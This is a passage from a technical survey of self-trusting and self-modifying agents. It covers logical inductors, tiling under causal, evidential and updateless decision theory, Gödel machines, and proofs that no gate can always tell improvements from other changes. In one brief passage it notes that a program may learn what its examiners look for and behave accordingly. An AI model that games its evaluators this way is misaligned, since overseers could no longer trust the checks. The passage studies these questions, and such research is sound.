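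The existence proof shows that some coherent assignment matches its own description. Each coherent assignment Q has a list of the statements "a < P(φ) < b" that would be true if the symbol P stood for Q, and a collection of all the coherent assignments that are certain of everything on that list. An assignment matches its own description if it belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists as long as the collections don't change abruptly when Q changes slightly. The intervals help meet this condition because an open interval that contains a number also contains every number close enough to it, whereas a list of exact values would become false at the slightest change. The proof gives no method for computing P.

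P also can't assign probability 1 to the principle it satisfies. If the reasoner were certain of the principle and of its own coherence, it could repeat the argument above and become certain that P(G) is exactly one half. It would then conclude that G is false and give it probability 0, which contradicts P(G) being one half. So a consistent reasoner can have this kind of self-knowledge but can't be sure of it in general, much as a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency. According to the walkthrough, nobody then knew whether a weaker but still useful principle could be both true of P and assigned probability 1 by P.

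Philosophers still study probabilities that apply to statements about those same probabilities. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) studies them in a deliberately sparse language, whose only symbol outside logic and mathematics stands for rational degree of belief.

### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes probabilities that a computer can calculate. It treats P_n(φ), the probability of φ on day n, as the price that day of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a separate program slowly proves theorems.

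Traders look for mistakes in the prices. If φ costs 40 cents and ¬φ costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1, without knowing what φ means. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trading program can exploit. A program exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and it is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

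To find such prices, the algorithm gives each trading program a budget and combines more and more of the programs into one large trader. On day n it sets prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whichever statements turn out to be true. The large trader's total gain is therefore at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1, so no program included in it can make unlimited profits.

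The traders have to respond gradually to prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If a trader bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above, no price would be stable. If it buys less and less as the price approaches 50 cents, a stable price exists. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences approach 50 cents as n grows. On any given day the price is either below 50 cents or not, but no efficient trader can profit by predicting which.

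A logical inductor can also come to trust a theory from experience. If it works from PA and PA is consistent, then by day n it is nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction of up to, say, 10^(10ⁿ) symbols. Any other computable limit works too. The inductor learns to trust stronger consistent theories this way, including ones that prove PA consistent. A program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would also do this, but it would trust inconsistent theories for a very long time. A logical inductor learns to recognise inconsistent theories early if an efficient program can list them.

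It never becomes certain that no proof in PA, however long, reaches a contradiction. The price of that statement settles strictly between $0 and $1, because both the statement and its denial are consistent with PA.

### Deferring to later beliefs

Van Fraassen's reflection principle, which ties present opinions to later ones, can be written as

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) = p) = p,

where the bar means "given that". Garrabrant and colleagues note that ordinary probability theory guarantees this sort of trust when opinions change only in response to new evidence. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 20% chance that a witness will name Miss Scarlet. That would make the detective 95% sure that Scarlet is guilty, and otherwise the detective would be 10% sure. The detective should then be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 27% sure today.

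The standard counterexamples involve opinions that change for other reasons, such as a drunk person's confidence about driving. Forgetting causes the same problem. Someone who had soup for lunch today may expect that in a year they will think there is only a 10% chance they had it, but they shouldn't start doubting it today.

A logical inductor changes its opinions by thinking for longer and seeing more theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its present probability for a statement approaches the probability it expects to have on a later day. If there were a lasting gap, a trader could buy shares while they were cheap and sell them later. They also prove a stronger property, which they call self-trust. Take a series of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that an efficient program can list, such as "the nth digit of π is 7", and let f(n) be some day after day n. Then

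E_n(1(φ_n) · S_n) ≳ p · E_n(S_n).

E_n is the value that the reasoner expects on day n, and 1(φ_n) is worth 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it isn't. S_n is a gradual switch. It is 0 if the reasoner's probability for φ_n on day f(n) is p or less, 1 if that probability is clearly above p, and somewhere in between if it is only just above p. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". Very roughly, the theorem states that

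P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

For example, suppose the reasoner assigns a 20% chance to later being clearly more than 95% sure of φ. It must then assign a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% to this happening and φ being true, but it can still consider φ unlikely today.

The switch has to be gradual. Let φ be "on day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be below one half". If that later probability is one half or more, φ is false, so the reasoner should give φ probability 0 on that supposition. A version of the theorem with a sharp cut-off would instead require at least one half. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the gradual version as giving the reasoner only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be extremely close to one half, it gives φ about one half. So van Fraassen's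 exact principle can fail for statements about one's own later opinion, even for someone who never drinks or forgets.

This trust is useful, but it isn't self-certification, because the reasoner doesn't prove that its later beliefs are true. It also isn't self-recommendation, because the theorem compares the reasoner only with its later self, not with rival methods.

The theorem also concerns the prices the algorithm would produce on day f(n) if it ran correctly. If someone damages the machine's memory before then, the machine may be running a different algorithm by that day. An agent that can rewrite itself would have to judge how likely that is, just as someone who expects to drink has to judge how much drinking will distort their opinions.

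### No deadline

Every guarantee so far concerns the long run. One can replace the prices for the first trillion days with nonsense, and the sequence is still a logical inductor. The self-trust theorem does not specify a day by which the error will be small.

No computable formula gives, for every theorem of PA and every level of confidence, a deadline by which a logical inductor will reach that confidence. If there were such a formula, you could decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while tracking φ's price. If φ is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, the price settles somewhere below $1, so it eventually misses one of the formula's deadlines. But no program can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem of PA, so there is no such formula.

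Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use. The algorithm is extremely slow, and it can't decide which questions are worth spending time on. An agent that needed to know about one faulty heater would have to wait while the market priced statements about everything else. So the question that started the regress of procedures, how much to think, is still open for such an agent.

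Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu have suggested another kind of reasoner, a heuristic estimator, that might trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. It takes a mathematical quantity and some informal arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It presumes that two things are independent unless an argument connects them. If a third of the numbers in some range have one property and a quarter have another, it guesses that a twelfth have both, and it raises the guess if given an argument that the properties tend to occur together. These guesses can change as the estimator learns more, whereas a valid proof stays valid, so the estimator could rely on its own output without treating it as final.

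In later work with colleagues, they argued that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates a quantity at 10 and expects, from the same arguments, to be 2 too low, it should have answered 12. A logical inductor achieves something similar in the long run. But they didn't have an algorithm for such an estimator, and the suggestion about self-trust is still a hope.

### From beliefs to decisions

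A logical inductor only forms beliefs. An agent could use those beliefs to choose the action with the highest expected value. The entry *tiling agents* lists two attempts from 2018, by a researcher who posts as Diffractor, to show that such an agent also trusts its own later choices.

The attempt from June concerns an agent that picks 0 or 1 each day and has a formula for the value of every endless series of picks. Under an assumption about how well the agent judges such series, it eventually expects its own picks over, say, the next ten days to do at least as well as those of certain rival programs. But the proof covers only rivals whose picks the agent can work out in advance, so it excludes any rival that responds to its surroundings or to the agent's later beliefs. It also excludes the successors most worth building, those that find plans their builder can't.

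Giving the agent a formula also avoids a difficulty that a more realistic agent would face. That agent would have to estimate a plan's expected value *given that* it follows the plan, which means dividing by the probability that it will follow the plan. If values run from 0 to 1 and the agent thinks this probability is one in a thousand, an error of 0.0005 in the number it divides changes the answer by 0.5. The agent also learns nothing from plans it never tries, so if it has never rewritten itself, it has no experience that could correct a mistaken belief about what rewriting would do.

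*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, posted that August, looks for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would approve successors in any environment. A logical inductor meets some of the conditions in the limit, but Diffractor warned that the proof might have serious problems.

Long plans are especially hard. In the June result, the agent's judgement has to be good after every series of picks it might have made over the period. There are 1,024 series for ten days and more than a billion for thirty. The agent eventually learns to judge any fixed number of them well, but if the period grows over time, the number of series may grow faster than the agent can learn to judge them.

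Small doubts also add up. Suppose a tomato crop needs watering every day for 90 days, and an agent is 99% sure that it will water the plants on any given day. If those doubts are independent, it is only about 40% sure that it will water them every day. It may then decide not to plant, even though the crop would be well worth growing if it kept watering.

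## Which decision rules would choose to keep themselves?

A decision procedure can be stable even if the agent can't prove anything about it. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with research on tiling agents, treats stability as a test that any good design should pass and notes that most existing decision theories fail it.

Two of those theories come from philosophy. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Wei Dai proposed a third theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. A UDT agent responds to each situation in the way it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

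### The causal agent rewrites itself

The causal and evidential theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

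An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

So it takes one box. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If that box has probability q of being full, taking it alone has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

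Now suppose the causal agent learns about the problem before the predictor examines it. Rewriting itself to take one box would affect the prediction, so by the agent's own causal standard the change raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. The agent would pay up to $979,000 for the change, so causal decision theory is not stable.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) works out what the agent would turn into. Suppose it can rewrite itself at noon on Tuesday. One predictor examined its code on Monday, and another will examine it on Wednesday. Rewriting can affect only Wednesday's prediction, so the agent builds a successor that takes one box from the Wednesday predictor and both from the Monday predictor. If Monday's prediction was right, the successor gets only $1,000 from the Monday predictor. The successor always acts as the agent would have wanted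 at noon on Tuesday, so it has no reason to change again, but its behaviour depends on when the agent happened to get the chance to rewrite itself.

A game between copies shows the same shift. Two identical agents each score 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. A causal agent that is about to be copied and play this game against its copy would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would then cooperate too. If it gets the chance only after the copying, it declines, even though its goals haven't changed. Each copy now takes the other's behaviour as fixed and expects to gain 1 by defecting, so both defect and score 1.

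The fixed date can cost the agent money. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" case, a researcher with the agent's original code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent hears about this in time to change itself so that it would refuse, and the researcher could predict that change from the original code. But the causal agent regards the researcher's conclusions from the old code as beyond its control. If he releases the virus anyway, refusing will cost the agent $50 million more than paying. It might therefore pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the change.

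*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses an argument that the causal agent could take one box without rewriting itself. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Suppose it thinks the chances are even, and a simulated agent would want the real one to be rich. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of giving up $1,000. The argument fails if the predictor instead uses, say, a psychological profile, because then there is no simulation that the agent could be.

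### Agents that learn too much

The evidential agent has no reason to rewrite itself for the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version with two transparent boxes, in which one box holds $1,000 and the predictor puts $1 million in the other only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. An evidential agent that sees the million already knows what is in both boxes, so it would take both. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty. Before the prediction, the agent would therefore have preferred to be one that leaves the $1,000.

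In another case, from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the program perfectly. He demands $100 million if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse. An evidential program that gets the demand pays, because paying would prove that there is no scandal.

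A program that pays will get the demand whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A program that refuses has an expected loss of only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. The evidential program would therefore rewrite itself to refuse before any demand arrived.

Neither causal nor evidential decision theory would choose to keep itself when facing counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent has seen heads, paying just loses $10. Causal and evidential agents both refuse at that point, so before the toss they would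 have wanted to bind themselves to pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays without having to bind itself.

In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent keeps its decision rule even when following it means a large loss. The agent uses functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, and asks what would follow if its decision function gave a different answer. A blackmailer sends letters demanding $1,000 to agents she expects to pay, and an agent that gets a letter and refuses loses $1,000,000. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents that would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses even after it gets a letter. It also doesn't want to switch to causal decision theory, even for an hour, because agents that would switch get more letters. If her error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100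 on average and the agent would pay.

*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* objects that an agent that updates on evidence has a reason to stop updating for future decisions, but no reason to ignore what it already knows. Someone who learns how the coin landed before hearing about Omega's offer never had a chance to gain from it, and Omega could keep asking for another $10 on the same toss. A UDT agent might pay every time, for the sake of worlds that its designers already know aren't real. The essay favors agents that keep learning until they know at least as much as their designers, even if those agents aren't stable at first.

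How much evidence a UDT agent ignores depends on the problem. Demski and colleagues vary the mugging by giving Omega a coin with an unknown bias and letting the agent watch some practice tosses. Suppose these suggest a 95% chance of heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, and the agent refuses. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent pays however the practice tosses came out, just as it would with a fair coin.

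Early commitments are also a problem for an agent that is still working out the consequences of its beliefs. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so a commitment based on them would be close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it later works out whenever that is an advantage, but they don't yet have a precise way to do this.

### A short theorem about UDT

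Although UDT seems to remove the need for commitments, Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof that it tiles. To prove that it does, they describe an agent by its policy, a complete list of its responses to everything it might observe, including the contents of its memory. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning that they force certain entries on the list. Each such act has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to solder.

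The *effective policy* is the list with each self-modifying act replaced by its double and the forced responses written in directly. It produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

Dai proposed two versions of UDT. Both use the agent's prior expectations, the ones it has before observing anything, and u stands for utility.

- **UDT 1.1** chooses the policy π that maximises E(u | my policy is π).
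- **UDT 1.0** waits for an observation o and chooses the act a that maximises E(u | my response to o is a).

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, a self-modifying policy can't be better than its effective policy, which UDT 1.1 has also considered. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

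This proof explains very little about trust, because the agent chooses all its responses at once and never has to rely on a later decision. No realistic agent could work this way, since even 100 possible observations with two responses to each give more than 10³⁰ policies to compare. The result also doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle, because the agent already knows what it will do later.

UDT 1.0 makes one decision at a time, which can leave it with less than it could have got. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that its other press is green, whatever it does now, then green is worth $2 and red is worth $4, so it presses red both times and gets $5. If it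 could press green and force its other press to be green too, it would, so UDT 1.0 isn't stable here. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and chooses green twice.

The first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such traps by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good to the agent as the actual response. The button example violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but each green press looks worse to the agent than pressing red.

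The proof supposes that the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying act. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is just as good overall as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to the same observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying act. But that response isn't self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition. Demski and colleagues call the coordination assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it makes the agent trust its decisions by assuming that it already considers them good.

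### Reasoning about a later choice

Their other theorem for UDT 1.0 has the agent reason about how it will decide. Suppose a greenhouse robot can fill a stove at dusk or save the fuel. At midnight it can light the stove or close the vents, but it has lost its memory of dusk and can't see whether the stove is full. It expects these values:

| | Light the stove at midnight | Close the vents at midnight |
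|---|---|---|
| Fill the stove at dusk | 90 | 60 |
| Save the fuel at dusk | 40 | 70 |

At dusk, the robot could also fill the stove and rewire itself so that it is certain to light the stove. The theorem shows that it does not need to rewire itself.

1. Filling and rewiring is worth the same as filling, pretending to rewire, and lighting the stove anyway. That is worth 90. (**Limited Self-Modification** and **Fine-Grained Fairness**.)
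2. The best pair of acts in the table is worth at least this much.
3. Suppose the robot fills the stove and knows only that its midnight act will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair". It must expect at least 90. (**Faith in Joint Argmax**; "argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
4. The midnight act in the best pair is also the one that UDT 1.0 will select at midnight. (**Action Coordination**.)
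5. The robot already knows that it will do what UDT 1.0 selects, so it expects at least 90 from filling the stove. (**Knowledge of Decision Procedure**.)

So rewiring adds nothing, and the robot never had to predict that it would light the stove.

Under Limited Self-Modification, each self-modifying act can force the agent's response to only one other observation, and that response can't itself be a self-modification. This restriction is severe, and the theorem doesn't cover an agent that replaces its whole decision procedure, because that would change many responses at once. Demski and colleagues think they can relax the restriction considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change.

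The Action Coordination assumption rules out traps like the one with the buttons. UDT 1.0 chooses what the robot does at midnight based on what it probably did at dusk. If the robot is 90% confident that it filled the stove, lighting it is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 and closing the vents is worth 61, so it lights the stove and the assumption holds. If it is only 40% confident, lighting the stove is worth 60 and closing the vents is worth 66, so it closes the vents. The assumption then fails, and the robot would have a reason to rewire itself. The assumption is plausible when one choice hardly affects the other, but it requires the agent to be *certain* that there is no trap.

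An earlier version of the theorem applies only if knowing one act never changes which response to another observation is best. It wouldn't apply to the robot, because the best response is to light the stove after filling it but to close the vents after saving the fuel.

Knowledge of Decision Procedure requires the robot to be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, but real machines break. If the robot sees a 5% chance that a fault will make it close the vents after filling the stove, filling is worth only 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 = 88.5. Rewiring, which the formalism treats as certain to work, is still worth 90.

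*Communication & Trust* (2025), a later paper by Demski, gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, instead of treating self-modifications as a separate class of acts that always work (Demski, *Understanding trust project update*). Demski considers it an incremental improvement. The idea grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that UDT agents might communicate with one another (abramdemski, 2025).

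### Knowing how good a choice will be

Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest assumption to accept. With thousands of possible acts, the robot might easily estimate the value of any one pair but need a long computation to find the best pair. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the best pair includes lighting the stove and a 20% chance that it includes closing the vents. After filling the stove, it expects 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 from "whichever act belongs to the best pair". Rewiring itself to light the stove is worth 90, so it would rather fix that choice now than leave it to a later calculation.

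Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A weaker form is reasonable. If you have already found a move that gives you a 60% chance of winning, you can expect to end up with one at least that good, because you can always go back to it. But if there is another move you would rate at 75% if you looked at it, the assumption requires you to expect at least 75% before you have found it. The agent doesn't have to know its later act, but it has to value that act as highly as if it knew what the act would be, which comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

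The assumption also allows overestimates. Suppose a player expects a 95% chance of winning with whatever move they choose. They satisfy the assumption however badly they play, and they see no need to improve. So an agent can meet this condition for stability through overconfidence as well as good judgement.

The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' framework of self-referential probabilities could make this coherent, but a computer couldn't run it.

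An unsigned web note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by up to ε. The remaining steps of the proof don't increase the error, so the agent can rate modifying itself at most ε better than not doing so. In the robot's case, ε is 6, the difference between 90 and 84.

The note then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns the value of each pair of acts. It argues that the average error shrinks to zero under further conditions. One set of conditions requires, among other things, that the agent's response to one observation carry no information about its response to the other. Alternatively, the agent can keep trying every pair forever, but less and less often. The agent wouldn't have to actually modify itself, because under the fairness assumption it can learn the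 value of self-modifications from the harmless doubles.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* points out that its argument fails when an agent explores, because an exploring agent doesn't always take the act it considers best. The note allows for this by making exploration too rare to affect the long-run average.

But a good average does little to protect against a permanent change. Suppose the robot strongly prefers to rewire itself on nights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By night 1,024 there have been only 11 such nights, about 1% of the total, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Yet the robot would have rewired itself on the first night. By the note's own account, an agent with only one decision to make also can't use the exploration route.

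### Do the fairness assumptions build in the answer?

Some assumption about fairness is unavoidable. If the world paid $1,000 to every agent that rewired itself, any agent that wanted money would rewire itself. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair, roughly, if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor's choice depends only on which boxes the agent will take, not on how the agent decides.

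Fairness is almost enough to explain why a UDT 1.1 agent would keep its decision rule. The agent already considers every policy, and under the fairness assumption, self-modification is useful only for changing behaviour. But fairness doesn't make every rule stable. The button problem is fair, and a UDT 1.0 agent still wants to modify itself there.

The formal assumption, Fine-Grained Fairness, is partly about the agent, because it requires the agent to expect the same value from rewiring itself as from only pretending to and then acting the same way. A causal agent's expectations in Newcomb's problem violate this assumption, even though the problem is fair. Before the prediction, the agent values rewiring itself to take one box at $990,000. It values pretending to rewire and later taking one box at only $10,000, because it expects the predictor to see an agent that takes both boxes and doesn't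 think its later choice can affect the prediction.

An updateless agent can violate it too. *In defense of open minded UDT* includes an objection to a version of UDT that treats its choices as evidence. A later decision may be correlated with facts that an earlier one isn't, and the earlier agent may not want its successor to act on those correlations. For example, a programmer's decision to make a machine cooperate with strangers may be evidence about what other programmers will do. If the machine makes the decision itself a thousand years later, its choice may be better evidence about other machines. The machine cooperates in both cases, but the two decisions have different expected values, so the programmer may prefer to fix the machine's choice in advance.

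The reply there is that theorems about tiling always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is *when* a rule tiles. That seems right, but it makes it more important that the assumptions are plausible. Even the informal idea of fairness is hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular agent, Fiona. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet Fiona always loses and others might win. They don't know a general way to turn such a game into an equivalent one for a different agent.

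Policy Fairness also ignores how much computing an agent needs, so two agents that behave alike do equally well even if one needs more. The agent in the parable of the predator changed its procedure to do the same job faster, and under Policy Fairness that change would gain it nothing. The theorems for UDT therefore don't apply to an agent that wants a new decision procedure because its current one is too slow.

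## What happens when a program may rewrite its own top level?

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides when to rewrite, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth more than carrying on as before. The program can gain by rewriting itself to do the same job faster.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for example by running a greenhouse, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and what the machine should maximise, normally its expected total reward over the rest of its life. They also specify the resources that each computation uses, including the proof search.

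Besides deducing theorems, the machine can read part of its memory and record the contents as a theorem. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

The search produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving a "target theorem" of the form

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t),

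where u is the expected reward from then on. The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking the theorem takes time too. Schmidhuber also allows a version with ≥ in place of >. A machine that used it would accept any rewrite that it could prove harmless, so it might replace itself without preferring to, as a satisficer might.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite available now would bring the machine's total reward to 120. If the machine waited, it would find another within the hour that would bring the total to 150, but making the first rewrite would prevent it from making the second. Not switching is then worth 150, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it is worth more than waiting for the search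 to produce an alternative.

A similar argument applies to the stack of meta-procedures. A new proof searcher will make its own later rewrites, which may include another proof searcher. The value of switching to it includes the effects of all these rewrites, so one proof covers a change and everything that follows from it, and the machine needs no separate procedure for judging how it judges changes. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta-levels into one.

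But the machine still has to find that proof. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs, halving a program's share for each extra bit of length. If a 20-bit program would find the proof in a thousand steps, the search could take about a million times as long. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor stays the same as problems get harder. The machine can replace the searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher has to find the first proof. The machine starts that search without having proved that it is worth the time, and the agent in the parable of the predator died because it spent time in a similar way.

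### What the machine takes for granted

A rewrite may replace anything except some parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. It may even replace the axioms, the utility function and the routine that checks for target theorems. But the first rewrite has to pass the original check, which uses the original axioms and utility function. Those never passed such a check themselves, so they limit how far the machine can endorse itself.

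Suppose the axioms falsely state that a heater uses no electricity. The machine may then prove that it should rewrite itself to leave the heater on all summer. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. But a false axiom about a heater need not lead to a contradiction, so the argument seems to require that the axioms also be true.

The machine also has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, since he thinks humans couldn't do much about such an improvement either. That seems hasty, because people often adopt improvements based on tests.

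### Replacing the proof searcher with an equal

Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile, without calculating the size of the gain. Fallenstein and Soares give reason to think proofs about new searchers are harder than they look. They describe an agent that is considering a successor of the same design. Both take a default act unless they have a proof that an alternative is at least as good.

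Suppose there is a 30% chance that the successor will face a frost, a 60% chance of mild weather, and a 10% chance that the machine will break down and stop following its program. The successor's default act is worth 0.8 in a frost and 0.9 in mild weather, and a breakdown leaves 0.2. If the successor always took its default act, installing it would be worth

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.80.

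If the agent's default is worth 0.78, it should install the successor, as long as the successor never does worse than its default act. The successor departs from its default only when it has proved that doing so is at least as good, so the agent needs to know that what the successor proves is true. The Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from knowing this if both use the same theory.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that this agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its default is to go on choosing acts by the same method, and that the target theorem then becomes very difficult to prove. One reason seems to be that both sides of the comparison depend on proofs the machine hasn't found yet. Even doubling the searcher's speed is hard to justify, because it would bring future rewrites forward, which helps only if those rewrites are good. The machine will make them only after proving that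 they are, but it can't prove in general that its proofs are right. It therefore can't use the general argument that would satisfy its designer, though it might find another argument for a particular change.

A Gödel machine doesn't need a proof to keep its current software. It can therefore keep running its proof searcher even though it might be unable to prove that it should replace that searcher with an identical copy.

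### A gate that is always right

A Gödel machine's check is one example of a gate, a procedure that decides whether to accept a proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can be a gate that always reaches a decision, accepts every genuine improvement and rejects every other change.

The proof gives a program a score of 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. Let V be a gate that takes the current program p and a candidate q and always returns yes or no. Let p be a program that just outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate q works as follows.

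1. Run V on p and q. (A program can refer to its own code, as Turing's program P did.)
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

V always answers, so q always outputs something. If V accepts q, then q scores 0, so V has accepted a change that isn't an improvement. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does and that ranks some program above another.

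Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute. Their proof also constructs the candidate that defeats a given gate. That candidate is contrived, but it resembles a more ordinary case, a program that has learned what its examiners look for and behaves accordingly.

A searcher has less to do than a perfect gate, which must judge every candidate. It only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals if the list contains any, and it may read the code that generates the list. But suppose the first proposal is a program that runs the searcher on this same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if not, and every other proposal is a copy of p. If the searcher picks the first proposal, it has picked something no better than p. If it picks anything else, or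 nothing, it has missed the only improvement.

Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help either. Suppose it always stops, however the coins fall, and judges each candidate correctly with probability at least two-thirds. An ordinary program could then work through all the possible sequences of tosses and give the more probable answer. That program would be a gate that is always right, which can't exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

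A gate that decides which rewrites to accept can be limited to one kind of mistake. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. The Gödel machine is a more useful example, because it accepts only improvements if its axioms are true. But Moser and colleagues show that any gate based on checking proofs misses infinitely many improvements. Let q be a program that plainly outputs 1. It is an improvement on p exactly when p never outputs 1. If a proof existed in every such case, we could find out whether any program outputs 1 by running it while searching for a proof that it doesn't, because either the program would output 1 or the search would find a proof. No program can settle this in every case, so some of the proofs don't exist. If only finitely many were missing, we could add those cases to the program by hand, so infinitely many must be missing.

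### Tests with a time limit

The impossibility no longer holds if the score depends only on what a program does within a fixed number of steps. A searcher with a fixed number of proposals, and a time limit for generating each one, can run all the proposals and pick one that beats the current program. The trick candidate scores 0 because it would have to run the whole searcher inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit. Moser and colleagues provide computer-checked proofs of this result and of the theorems about ordinary gates and searchers.

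But a guarantee about the tested score doesn't extend to the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the two scores move in opposite directions. Here is the construction with ten tasks.

| Updates so far | Tasks solved at once | Tasks solved after the time limit | Tasks failed | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
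| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

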